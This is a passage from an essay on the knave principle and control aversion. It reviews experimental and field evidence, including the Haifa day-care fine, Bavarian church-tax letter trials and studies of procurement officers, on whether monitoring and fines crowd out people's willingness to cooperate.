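L also varies between populations. In *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) ran an extended version of the game online with 721 working-age Germans. They measured *control aversion*, doing less because one is being controlled, and found more of it among West Germans than East Germans. The two groups made similar efforts when they were not controlled. Among people born before 1980, the difference arose because a larger share of West Germans were control-averse, though they reduced their effort about as much as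 control-averse East Germans did. A founder who estimated L from one country's students could therefore be badly wrong about another country's officials.

The effect is even harder to find outside the laboratory. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, by Landry, Lange and colleagues, found little support for it in a field experiment with nearly 3,000 households.

### The day-care fine in Haifa

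Critics of the knave principle more often cite a field experiment whose results were much worse for the constraint. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the parents' contract specified no consequence for lateness. If parents were late, a teacher waited with the child, and they rarely came after 4:30.

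Research assistants counted late pick-ups for four weeks. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child picked up ten or more minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the teachers who stayed behind got none of the money. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table gives averages calculated from the weekly counts.

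| Weeks | Late pick-ups per week, six centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–12 | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| 13–16 | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The sample was only ten centres, but the pattern was very consistent. While the fine was in force, late pick-ups rose by at least five a week in all six centres that had it. They rose in only one of the other four, by less than one a week. If the fine had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 210 chance of the six largest increases all occurring in the six centres with fines.

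The fine failed, but it did not turn most parents into knaves. The six centres had 202 children, so each handled an average of about 168 pick-ups in a five-day week. About 95 percent of these were on time before the fine, and about 88 percent were still on time when lateness peaked. The field data show that the losses exceeded the gains, but they cannot be divided into G and L because nobody knows which parents would have come late if they had cared only about their own convenience.

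The usual explanation is that parents began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. Babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a fine of 10 shekels for up to half an hour of care was about the going rate or slightly above it.

But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's sense of duty changes. Before the fine, parents could not know how the owner would respond if they came late too often, and she might even have expelled the child. In their model, some owners are willing to expel a child and others can only charge a fine. The introduction of the fine gave parents reason to think that nothing worse would happen. Parents tested this by coming late a little more often, saw no further reaction, and continued. When the centres withdrew the fine, parents still had no reason to fear anything worse.

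The weekly data fit this account fairly well. In the first week of the fine, late pick-ups in the six centres fell slightly to an average of 6.5, then climbed for several weeks. If the notice had immediately changed how parents thought about lateness, late pick-ups should have jumped sooner. But the slow rise also fits a norm that weakened as parents noticed others paying, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

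The fine crowded out civic virtue if it displaced a moral obligation. But it may instead have weakened a deterrent by revealing that the owner was mild. Hume's followers could then defend the knave principle by arguing that the centres should have set a larger fine or kept the threat of expulsion.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the explanations. They described a similar day-care centre to people recruited through Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked how late they would expect to be. The fine reduced expected lateness, and respondents' stated moral and social concerns did not shift in the way the price explanation predicts. When the fine ended, respondents returned to their earlier answers.

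Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. Hypothetical choices exaggerated the harm of control in the transfer game, so it is somewhat surprising that they showed none here. Perhaps people who only imagine a fine fall back on the common-sense view that fines deter. The survey is too weak to overturn the evidence from how parents in Haifa actually behaved.

A better comparison is a real fine that the Paris suburb of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced for parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 percent.

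Deschamps and Pénin point to differences in how the town designed and introduced the fine. The town included parents in the working group that planned it. It told families about the trouble that lateness caused the staff and said little about the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child.

Each theory could explain part of the improvement. Frey would point to the consultation and Bowles to the message about the staff. In Gneezy and Rustichini's model, the threat of exclusion would matter because parents could not conclude that a fine was the worst outcome. Since the town introduced everything at once, nobody can tell how much each measure contributed. The figures also compare one year with the next in a single town, so something else may have changed.

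Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières before the fine, at about 6 pick-ups in 1,000 compared with nearly 50 in 1,000 in Haifa. The mayor complained of a parent who had been seen shopping at a supermarket before arriving an hour late without an apology. If the few latecomers were mostly people like that, the fine fell on the parents whose behaviour it was most likely to improve. Even so, the case shows that fining late parents does not have to backfire.

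### Talk and weak regulation in a Colombian forest game

Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran their experiment in rural Colombia with people who depended on forests that are easy to exhaust. In the game, as Bowles describes it, each villager in a group privately chose how many months to spend taking wood from a shared forest. Each villager earned more by taking more, but the group did best if everyone took much less than was best for them individually.

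The villagers played eight rounds without talking. They took a little over three months less than would have maximized their own earnings, about half the reduction of roughly six and a half months that would have been best for the group. This restraint measures how much they cared about something other than their own earnings, so it is the most that a constraint could crowd out.

The experimenters then let some groups talk face to face between rounds, although they could not make binding promises. These groups' restraint rose to four months or more and stayed there. Other groups could not talk, but the experimenters announced the best level for the group and said they would monitor the villagers and fine anyone who exceeded it. The expected fine was too small to make compliance profitable, so a selfish villager would still take too much.

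At first the announcement seemed to work very well, because villagers kept close to the recommended level. After two rounds they began to drift from it, and in the last three rounds they acted almost exactly in their own interest, given the fine. By then they were giving up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as villagers in the groups that talked.

L was close to its upper limit of three months, since almost all the earlier restraint disappeared. But Bowles's figures measure restraint, not conservation. The forest didn't necessarily lose three months of protection per villager, because the fine also lowered the amount a selfish villager would take (G). If G had been two months, the forest would have lost one month of protection per villager, while a G of four months would have left it better off.

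For the first two rounds under the regulation, people followed it more closely than their self-interest required, perhaps because the announcement told them what they ought to do. This complicates the view that a fine immediately signals selfishness. People may have stopped complying when they noticed that the fine was weak and that others were ignoring the regulation. In that case poor enforcement caused the damage, and a fine large enough to deter selfish villagers might also have kept the willing ones cooperating. The experiment compared weak regulation with conversation but did not test strong regulation.

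### Paying people to taste cookies

The psychological experiments behind Frey's theory usually have two sessions. Researchers pay one group in the first session, for example $1 for each puzzle solved, but not in the second, and they never pay a comparison group. If the paid group does less in the second session than the comparison group, researchers conclude that pay has reduced that group's enjoyment of the task.

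Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed more than 100 such tests in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*. The typical sample was only 15 people, Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. Researchers could measure how long people spent on the task, how much they produced or how fast they worked, but none of the tests reported all three. The choice of measure can decide the result, because someone who solves the same number of puzzles in less time looks less interested if researchers measure time spent and more productive if they measure speed.

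Their own experiment used volunteers who agreed to taste and rate cookies and did not know they were taking part in research. Some learned at the start of the first session that they would get 75 cents per cookie rated. They rated 62 percent more cookies than unpaid volunteers and worked 29 percent faster. At the second session, the organisers told them that the pay had ended. They still rated slightly more cookies than the volunteers who had never been paid, and worked faster.

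The one sign of damage was that ratings from people who had unexpectedly lost their pay seemed sloppier, though Esteves-Sorenson and Broce call this evidence more speculative. The sloppiness looks more like annoyance at not being paid as expected than lost enjoyment. Pay also did not harm the performance of a third group, which knew from the beginning that only the first session would be paid.

This weakens the psychological basis of Frey's theory, as does research on volunteers elsewhere. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 studies of people who contribute to open-source software and similar projects, and found no sign that money crowded out enjoyment. The data are mostly correlational, and paid programmers may differ from volunteers in many ways. Neither study tested a constraint or a duty, so the results offer little evidence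 about whether an honest clerk resents an audit. A critic of Hume can therefore give up the claim that money crowds out enjoyment and still rely on the transfer game, where people reacted to distrust.

### Who imposes the rule

If distrust causes the harm, the same constraint should do less harm when no player chose to impose it. Falk and Kosfeld tested this by having the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum of 10. Agents had the same options as when a principal imposed that minimum, but they sent about 29 units on average, compared with 17.5 under a principal's minimum and 23.0 when a principal left them free.

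If 30 percent of agents are again knaves, L changes from a loss of about 12 units to a gain of about 4. This is strong evidence for Bowles's explanation about information, and it counts against the idea that people resent any limit on their freedom. It may overstate the contrast, though. Agents who never had the option of sending less than 10 might not have felt limited, and a transfer of 30 may look less generous on a scale that starts at 10 than on one that starts at zero.

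Unlike the experimenters' minimum, constitutions are chosen by people, usually for reasons that involve distrust. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, come closer to that case. In their model, the agent would feel guilty if she gave the principal less than he expected. When he imposes a minimum, she infers that he expects little, so she can send little without feeling guilty. They predicted that she would infer less from a control that also applied to others, or from one that protected something the principal already owned. In their experiments, the hidden costs of control were lower under either condition.

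Many constitutional checks meet both conditions. For example, a law requiring two signatures on every treasury payment applies to whoever holds the office and protects money that already belongs to the public, so an honest treasurer has little reason to feel insulted by it.

A constitution can also bind the people who write it, if they expect to hold office themselves. In a version of the transfer game where the two sides first made an informal agreement, a minimum that applied to both did not reduce voluntary transfers.

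Frey would also expect people to accept a rule more readily if they had a vote on it. Testing this is difficult because groups that vote for a strict rule may already be more cooperative than groups that reject it. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had subjects play a game in which each player earns more by cheating, although all earn more if everyone cooperates. The subjects then voted on whether to introduce a penalty for cheating someone who cooperates. A computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or make the choice itself. The experimenters could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same penalty, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had imposed it.

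The penalty increased cooperation more when it came from the vote. In an early version of the paper, its effect was about 40 percent larger with the vote than without it. The vote may have made the penalty feel more legitimate, as Frey would expect. Players may also have taken the successful vote as a sign that many others wanted to cooperate. This matters because, with the penalty in place, players gain by cooperating only if the other player is likely to cooperate too.

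Either explanation supports Frey's case for referendums more than it supports an old constitution. Hardly any living American has voted on the separation of powers. For most people, a constitution is closer to the minimum that the experimenters set than to the vote, because it was already in place when they were born or immigrated.

### Whether a general rule signals distrust

These experiments suggest, as Sliwka's model implies, that a rule conveys little distrust when it applies to everyone and nobody chose it with a particular person in mind. The 12-unit loss in the transfer game is therefore a poor guide to how a second chamber or an executive veto affects willing politicians.

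But the fine in Haifa was also general. It applied to every parent at the centre, and the notice named nobody. The regulation in Colombia applied equally to every villager in the group. People behaved more selfishly in both cases, so applying a rule to everyone is not enough to protect civic virtue.

Both of these rules put a low price on bad conduct. The experimenters' minimum in the transfer game had no price, because an agent could not pay to send less than 10. One plausible reading is that people don't feel insulted by a rule that applies to everyone, but still treat a small fine as a fee. Most of the constitutional checks that Hume's followers recommend would then avoid the problem, since a legislator can't pay to ignore a veto. Fines for missing votes or for declaring a gift late might not, because a politician could decide that the fine is worth paying. This reading rests on very few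 experiments. If Gneezy and Rustichini are right that the fine in Haifa mainly revealed how mild the owners were, the problem there was also a weak penalty.

The games also measure generosity, which matters less in a treasury than in a charity. An agent who sends nothing has broken no rule and taken nothing that belonged to the principal. When a minimum leads her to send 15 instead of 30, she has become less generous without becoming a knave. Similarly, a treasurer who resents an audit might stop staying late to help colleagues without ever considering theft. If one unit of theft does as much harm as five units of lost helpfulness, even the original result for a minimum of 10 favours the constraint, with 15 units gained per head against 8.5 lost.

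General rules also need particular people to apply them. Suppose a constitution creates an auditor-general and lets her investigate three ministries a year. The law implies nothing about any minister's honesty, but a minister whose department she picks will wonder why, which puts him in much the same position as an agent whose principal imposed a minimum. She could avoid this by choosing the ministries by lot. But then she could not concentrate on the departments with the worst records, as a regulator using Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid would, and more of her audits would fall on ministers who had done nothing to deserve one.

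## Evidence from taxes, payments and mandates

Citizens are easier to study than ministers. A church or a survey firm can send thousands of citizens slightly different letters and compare the responses, whereas parliaments are unlikely to let researchers audit ministers at random. Some of these studies recorded what people paid, while others asked how they would react to a hypothetical policy.

### Money for a nuclear waste site

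In 1997, Frey and the economist Felix Oberholzer-Gee published surveys of Swiss residents who might have had to live near a nuclear waste repository. In one, 50.8 percent of 305 people were willing to accept the site, but acceptance fell to 24.6 percent with an offer of compensation. In another, of 206 people, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), the size of the offer made no difference.

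Compensation should make a site more attractive, so the drop in support when residents were offered money looks like strong crowding out. The offer may also have won over a few residents who would otherwise have refused. If so, more than half of those in the first survey who were willing to accept the site without compensation turned against it when offered money.

The offer rested on the same assumption as the knave principle, that private interest is what moves people. Some residents may have resented that assumption, even though the offer did not threaten or accuse anybody.

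The offer of money may also have frightened the Swiss residents. The economist Bolle contrasts the usual account of the case with Bénabou and Tirole's idea that such an offer can act as a warning. People may suspect that a government willing to pay them to live near a repository knows it is dangerous. On this reading, residents kept their civic virtue but changed their minds about the risk. The flat response to larger offers does not show which account is right, since a larger sum might alarm people more but would also compensate them better.

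*The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines* (Simora, 2017) reports a larger survey in Germany, in which about 6,600 people voted in a hypothetical referendum on new overhead lines near their homes. A randomly chosen third were told nothing about money. The rest were told either that each household would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year, or that their community would receive the same amount per household.

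| Offer per household per year | In favour, money to households | In favour, money to the community |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| €250 | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| €500 | 64.4% | 67.7% |

The two smaller household payments reduced support by about 5 points. Neither the €500 payment nor any of the community payments had a statistically significant effect. If money mainly signalled danger, the community payments should have reduced support too, so the pattern slightly favours crowding out. But respondents learned that the community would have to spend its money on conservation and the landscape, which may have made the offer seem less like compensation for danger. Simora leaves both explanations open.

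Even if all of the German loss was crowding out, it was about a fifth of the loss in the larger Swiss survey. American results differ from both. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports that rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition among Nevada residents. Their willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk was, especially to future generations, and their view of the risk depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. A later survey report, the US Department of Energy's *Public Preferences Related to Consent Based Siting* (2013), found that substantial payments to the host state and community modestly increased support.

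The Swiss do not seem to object to compensation itself. In a more recent poll, reported in gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71 percent agreed that the host region should get a reward if it was not excessive. That is a judgment about fairness, though, and people who approve of paying a region might still dislike being offered cash themselves. Offers of money for unwanted sites sometimes backfire, but the 26-point fall is a poor guide to their usual effect.

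### A tax that nobody enforced

A tax in Bavaria provides better evidence, because researchers could see both what people owed and what they paid. Protestants there owe a local church tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on income. Every May the church writes to its members to ask them to calculate and pay what they owe. The church can check their incomes against state tax records, but until 2012 it never had. It also encourages people to pay extra and treats the surplus as a donation.

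Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, worked with the church in one metropolitan area to vary this letter. They randomly assigned 39,782 members to the usual letter or one of 12 new ones, then linked the payments to income tax records.

Among members who got the usual letter, 20.9 percent paid at least what they owed. Slightly more than half of them paid the exact amount, and the rest paid more. About nine in ten of the others paid nothing. So w, the share of willing people, was about 0.2, well below the share who returned favours in the laboratory games that Fehr and Gächter reviewed. A follower of Hume could reasonably take this as a warning against designing a tax around results from such games.

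Some of the evaders were probably not knaves, though. One new letter was shorter, stressed the legal duty to pay, and put the deadline and the rates on the first page instead of the second. Although it contained no threat, it raised the share of evaders who increased their payments from 6.1 percent to about 10.1 percent. A knave who knew that nobody was checking would have ignored it. Evidently some members had not understood what they owed or had not read the second page.

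The payments also contain unusually direct evidence of duty. They clustered sharply at the exact amount owed, even though nobody would have noticed a payment one euro short. People who only wanted to support their parish would have had no reason to choose that amount. Testing Frey's theory requires evidence about duty rather than enjoyment, and these people were paying out of duty before the church started checking them.

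### What the audit threats did

In three of the letters, the church said it would verify the incomes of one member in ten, one in five or one in two, "to ensure a fair tax collection". Dwenger and colleagues compared these with a letter in which the church said it would check nobody. They classified members as evaders or willing payers by what they had paid the year before.

The table gives the share of each group who paid more than their own average in earlier years. The "willing" column covers everyone who had paid at least what they owed, except in the last row, where it covers only those who had paid extra.

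| Change to the letter | Evaders who paid more | Willing members who paid more |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording, compared with the usual letter | 6.1% → 10.1% | 14.6% → 12.0% (not significant) |
| Audit threat, compared with a promise of no audits | 9.0% → 11.7% | 11.0% → 13.0% (not significant) |
| Reward, compared with simpler wording | 10.5% → 8.9% | 8.6% → 12.7% |

The audit threat led evaders to pay more but had no significant effect on people who paid willingly, who if anything paid slightly more. This is what separability predicts. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) conclude in the published paper, *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, that there was no crowding out.

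The test of gains and losses can be applied to the letter that threatened to check half the members. Evaders paid €4.05 on average when the church promised no audits, and the threat raised this by 28.6 percent, so G, the gain per evader, was about €1.16. The share of willing members, w, was 0.209, so the gain averaged over all members was 0.791 × 1.16, or about €0.92. The threat would have done more harm than good only if L, the loss per willing member, had exceeded 0.92 / 0.209, or about €4.40. The average payment among all who paid anything the year before was €31, so willing members would have had to withhold roughly a seventh of that.

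The data contain no evidence of a loss that large. The best estimate is that willing payers overpaid slightly more under the threat. At the low end of the 95 percent range, their overpayments fell by about 2 percent of the tax they owed, or €2 for someone in the top bracket.

That measure would hardly change if members who had always paid exactly what they owed stopped paying, because their overpayment was zero before and would still be zero. But if enough of them had stopped to cancel the gain, about 3 percent of all members would have started evading, while the threat led fewer than 2 percent to stop. The number of evaders would then have risen relative to exact payers. Instead, members who got this letter were about 21 percent less likely to evade, relative to paying exactly, than those who were promised no audits, so the constraint comfortably passes the test.

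The threat of an audit was not a very effective constraint. Evaders left about 88 percent of what they owed unpaid even when the church threatened to audit half the members, and this threat worked no better than threatening to audit a tenth of them. The church carried out the audits but fined nobody, and members had no experience of penalties.

The lack of crowding out is more interesting because the audit threat was weak. The fine in Haifa and the regulation in Colombia were also weak, but unlike them, the audit threat put no price on bad conduct. The letter also gave fairness as the reason for the checks, so an honest member could read it as a promise to deal with those who were taking advantage of him.

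In another letter, the church threatened to check half of the members who paid €10 or less and none of those who paid more. Payments clustered just above €10, as one would expect of knaves. Dwenger and colleagues estimate that the selective threat raised payments by 45 percent among the evaders it affected, compared with 29 percent for the threat to check half of everybody. A member who owed more than €10 and paid in full faced no check. Pettit would presumably approve, since the threat fell mostly on people whose conduct had already given the church a reason for it.

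The sums were small, and the taxpayers belonged to a church they could leave. Only about 1 percent of members leave in a typical year, and the letters did not change that rate. Members also resembled other local taxpayers in age and income. Still, someone who calmly accepts a letter from her church might react differently to a week-long government audit at her office.

### Rewards and blood

A critic of Hume could still hope that appreciation encourages willing people, even if distrust does them little harm. In four letters, the church offered members who paid at least €5 a chance to be thanked by name in a newspaper advertisement, to win €250 or €1,000, or both. The offers made members who had previously paid extra more likely to raise their payments, which is crowding in, but made evaders less likely to raise theirs.

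Dwenger and colleagues suggest that rewards remind people that payment is voluntary in practice. Generous members like the reminder, while evaders take advantage of it. Since evaders greatly outnumbered donors, rewards reduced compliance on average. This complicates Frey's hope that a constitution can convey trust to everybody at once, because the treatment that most encouraged donors in this church also encouraged evaders to keep their money.

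The positive response to cash prizes also conflicts with the British social researcher Richard Titmuss's famous 1970 claim, in Bolle's summary, that many blood donors stop giving once they are paid. Later field trials had mixed results. One found crowding out among women but not among men. In another, as Dwenger and colleagues note, Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer offered donors lottery tickets and donations increased. Titmuss may have been right about some donors and some kinds of payment, but not about payment in general.

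### Turning a gift into a tax

Catholics in another Bavarian city owe a similar levy of up to €15 a year. It is legally a tax, but the church there has collected it as a voluntary donation for decades. Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016), in *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation?*, used this arrangement to test how people respond when they learn that their donation is legally required.

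Researchers assigned 39,788 church members to receive one of four letters. The first was the usual request. The *donation letter* added that people in the highest income bracket were expected to give €15. The *compulsory tax letter* described the levy as part of the church tax and therefore compulsory. The *voluntary tax letter* said the same but added that the church would not collect it as a compulsory payment.

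Boyer and colleagues used eight years of payment records to measure how willing people had been to give before the experiment. Those who had given regularly did not react to either tax letter. Those who had given in only one of the eight years were 5.6 percentage points less likely to give under the voluntary tax letter than under the donation letter, a relative fall of about 19 percent. The average amount they gave was more than 40 percent lower.

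The compulsory tax letter had no significant effect on these occasional givers. Among people who had never given before, it raised the chance of paying by 0.6 percentage points, or about a quarter. The voluntary tax letter had no effect on this group. Because it reduced giving among the occasional givers and gained nothing from anybody else, it fails the test for any value of w below 1 that includes the occasional givers.

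Boyer and colleagues think that learning of the legal duty weakened the occasional givers' motivation in both groups, and that a duty which sounded binding made up for the loss. This is plausible, but payment responses to the two tax letters did not differ significantly. The voluntary tax letter may instead have confused people. The church described the payment as compulsory and then waived it in the same paragraph, so an occasional giver might have concluded that the church didn't need the money.

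The next year, everyone in these groups received the donation letter. Most of the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant, but occasional givers who had received the voluntary tax letter were still more likely to pay less than they had before the experiment. This is some evidence that a rule's effects can last after the rule is removed, though these people might simply have remembered that the levy is a tax.

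The results of the two church experiments can be reconciled by looking at what members already believed about the payment. Protestants knew that they owed a tax, so the audit threat changed only how likely the church was to check. Catholics had thought they were making a gift. Boyer and colleagues conclude that calling a payment a tax crowds out some willingness to pay, while enforcing an existing tax more strictly does little further damage. In Bowles's terms, the harm came from framing and did not require any sign of distrust.

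The Catholic results do not fit one part of Bowles's theory well. His formula with Polanía-Reyes implies that people with the strongest values lose the most motivation, yet regular givers showed no measurable loss. One explanation is that regular givers had motivation to spare and kept giving despite a small loss, while occasional givers were already so close to giving nothing that a slight discouragement was enough to stop them. If this is common, constraints may reduce civic behavior more among loosely attached citizens than among devoted ones.

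### How a tax office treats a mistake

Both churches contacted their members by letter, not in person. Frey expects more resentment when people deal closely with whoever enforces a rule, and contact by letter is not close enough to test that prediction.

*Tax Compliance as the Result of a Psychological Tax Contract* (Feld and Frey 2006) describes taxpayers and the state as partners in an unwritten agreement. Taxpayers declare their income honestly, and in return they expect useful services, fair political procedures and respectful treatment. The earlier *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey 1997) credits referendums with raising tax compliance, and the 2006 article adds that the conduct of tax officials also affects it.

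An official who finds an error in a tax return can suspect fraud and impose a penalty, or ask the taxpayer how it happened. If he made an honest mistake, the penalty will offend him and may make him less conscientious next year, while a friendly enquiry should preserve his goodwill. If he is a knave, the enquiry gives him time to think of an excuse. Feld and Frey accept this risk for small errors but want heavy penalties for serious fraud, because honest taxpayers need to know that cheats are not exploiting them.

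Feld and Frey's evidence comes from Swiss cantons, the regions that administer most income tax there. Cantons that checked returns more intensively had more evasion, while those with heavier fines had less. Feld and Frey infer that people experience checks as an intrusion. But cantons with more evasion have a reason to check more returns, which would produce the same link between checks and evasion even if nobody minded the checks. Their own theory makes this likely, since they argue that tax offices treat people respectfully only where morale is already high.

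The result for fines is also hard to reconcile with a general theory of crowding out, since fines are at least as much a threat as audits. Feld and Frey answer that a well-designed scale of fines treats minor lapses lightly and reserves severe penalties for fraud. This is close to Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and they cite his work with Toni Makkai on nursing homes, where purely punitive inspection teams increased non-compliance. If Feld and Frey are right, L depends less on how often officials check than on how they respond to violations. The Bavarian audit threat is consistent with this, because it was polite and accused nobody in particular.

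### Agreeing with a mandate

Unlike taxes, climate and public health rules may restrict what people do at home or affect their bodies. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports an April 2022 survey of a representative sample of 3,306 Germans about ten such policies. Five concerned climate: keeping living rooms at or below 21°C, eating less meat, not driving in city centres, giving up short flights and avoiding carbon-heavy products. The other five concerned Covid: using a tracing app, getting vaccinated, limiting contacts, limiting travel and wearing a mask.

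Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed with doing each thing themselves, once assuming the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and once assuming the government required it and checked. The difference between the two ratings measures control aversion. Schmelz and Bowles treat lower agreement under the requirement as crowding out and higher agreement as crowding in.

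Most people agreed with each of the ten behaviours when it was voluntary. Enforcement lowered average agreement, and the drop was 52 percent larger for the climate policies than for the Covid policies. For room temperature, 63 percent agreed when it was voluntary and 25 percent when the government enforced it. The share who did not agree at all rose from 11 to 43 percent.

People who thought a measure would work were usually less averse to enforcement, and those who felt that it did not restrict their freedom were much less averse. For masks and travel limits, people who strongly held either belief agreed more when the government enforced the rule. Some of them may have been willing to do their part only if others had to as well. These patterns do not prove that the beliefs caused the agreement. Schmelz and Bowles point out that a keen driver might decide car bans are useless because he does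 not want to stop driving.

For rules on meat and room temperature, people who believed the rules were effective, worried about the climate or trusted public institutions were no less averse to enforcement than others. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that rules affecting the body or the home provoke a reaction that reasons do not easily change, and that a lack of good alternatives makes it worse. Describing the rules as protection against free-riders or as a shared moral duty made little difference.

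Altruistic respondents in the German survey agreed more with voluntary measures and were more averse to enforcement. This supports Bowles's view that selfish people have little civic virtue to crowd out, but it is the opposite of what happened among Catholic donors. One difference is that the Catholics had to decide whether to pay, while the Germans only reported how they felt.

### Answers and actions

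That difference affects how far the survey can be trusted. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the transfer game, hypothetical choices showed much stronger control aversion than choices with real money. Schmelz and Bowles partly answer this concern with earlier waves of the same survey, in which people's agreement with voluntary Covid measures accurately predicted how many would later use tracing apps and get vaccinated. The answers were also not just passing moods, since control aversion towards Covid rules stayed much the same over two years, even though the rules and the disease changed a great deal.

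But the successful predictions concern voluntary measures, so they are evidence only that someone who says she would get vaccinated by choice probably will. The claim about crowding out depends on the answers about mandates, and the predictions do not show that someone who dislikes a mandate would behave worse under it.

Schmelz and Bowles asked whether people would be comfortable doing what the rule required, rather than whether they would comply, because they assume that most Germans would claim they would obey the law. A man who angrily turns down his heating counts as crowded out in their survey, although he uses as much gas as a neighbour who does so cheerfully. In the test of gains and losses, his anger adds nothing to L unless he acts on it, perhaps by turning the heating up when nobody can check or by voting for a party that would repeal the rule. Schmelz and Bowles are most concerned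 about the political reaction.

Evidence from actual purchases is more favourable to bans. Perino, Panzone and Swanson (2011), in *Crowding-in, crowding-out and over-crowding*, studied shoppers in a large supermarket chain who preferred products with a high carbon footprint. Carbon labels and a product ban both strengthened the shoppers' own motivation to switch to cleaner varieties. This shows that a ban can crowd motivation in when people have something else to buy, but it does not refute the survey, because losing one brand is a much smaller intrusion than a limit on meat. People also do not always treat a small charge as a licence to do what it discourages. Schmelz and Bowles themselves cite Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, which almost eliminated their use after 2002, apparently because it made shoppers think about the environment.

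Schmelz and Bowles want governments to keep mandates as an option even where people resent them. In their model, a city bans conventional cars from its centre. The ban weakens some drivers' wish to protect the climate, but it also makes conventional cars less useful. As more people buy electric cars, the prices of these cars fall and charging stations spread, which persuades others to switch. If the ban takes the city past a tipping point, the city can repeal it and electric cars will continue to spread. If the ban weakens people's wish to protect the climate too much, there is no tipping point, and the city has to enforce the ban for as long as it wants the cleaner cars.

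## Evidence from officials and politicians

Hume's advice was mainly about people with power over others, which drivers who resent a ban on cars have little of. Officials and politicians can also respond to a constraint by leaving their posts, an option most taxpayers don't have, and other people may decide not to apply.

A constraint can therefore change how officials behave, or it can change who the officials are. Suppose willing officials do a units of good work on average and knaves do b units. If a share w of officials are willing, the average official does

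wa + (1 − w)b.

Controls can change both how officials behave and who the officials are, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose 60% of an agency's officials are willing and produce 10 units of work each, while the other 40% are knaves who produce none, so average output is 6. New controls raise each knave's output to 2 but lead one in six willing officials to leave, and knaves take their places. Half the officials are now knaves, and average output is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 2), which is still 6. Someone who measured only the agency's output would conclude that the controls had made no difference.

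Most research on officials measures outcomes such as finished projects, prices paid or corruption detected. Few researchers have measured officials' motivation before and after a constraint was introduced. Outcome data can show whether a constraint did good on balance, but they seldom show whether it crowded out civic virtue. They also can't test Kogelmann's claim that politics makes knaves under any constitution.

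### Monitoring and discretion

Some of the figures most favourable to Frey and Bowles come from the Nigerian civil service. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, used independent engineers' assessments of how complete 4,700 public projects were. They also surveyed the organisations responsible about officials' autonomy and managers' use of incentives and monitoring. Completion rates were about 18 percent higher in organisations one standard deviation above average on autonomy, and about 14 percent lower in those one standard deviation above average on incentives and monitoring.

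These findings are associations, as Rasul and Rogger's wording makes clear. Managers may watch staff more closely because projects are already failing, just as Swiss cantons with more tax evasion have a reason to check more returns. The survey measure also combines incentives with monitoring, so we can't tell from it whether bonuses or checks were the problem. And if monitoring did slow projects down, officials may have been just as willing to do the work but had less time for it because they were filling in forms.

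An experiment in the Pakistani province of Punjab gets around the first of these problems. The economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, who summarise it in VoxDev's *Autonomy*, worked with about 600 officers who buy routine supplies for public offices. An officer normally needs a government accountant's approval before the state will pay. The researchers randomly chose some officers for more autonomy, meaning more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of documents an accountant could demand. Other officers could earn bonuses for getting good value, some got both changes, and the rest got neither.

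Giving the officers autonomy alone lowered prices by about 9 percent, with no loss of quality. If they had been knaves held back only by the accountants, more autonomy should have led to higher prices or worse goods.

Neither the effect of trusting the officers nor the effect of paying them bonuses looks much like crowding out. Trust lowered prices mainly where the accountant habitually held up approvals until the end of the financial year. If it had made officers more conscientious, prices should have fallen under prompt accountants too. Bonuses did little on average but lowered prices where accountants were prompt, so officers responded to money when they were free to act on it.

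The problem seems to have been that some accountants abused their power to delay, a risk whenever a founder appoints one potential knave to watch another. In the VoxDev article, the researchers argue that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and they recommend greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. Their proposal is closer to Pettit's approach than to Frey's, because officers keep their discretion until their records give someone a reason to take it away. It also suits small standard purchases better than a dam, where an auditor has no obvious price for comparison and the money may be gone before she arrives.

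### Staff who leave

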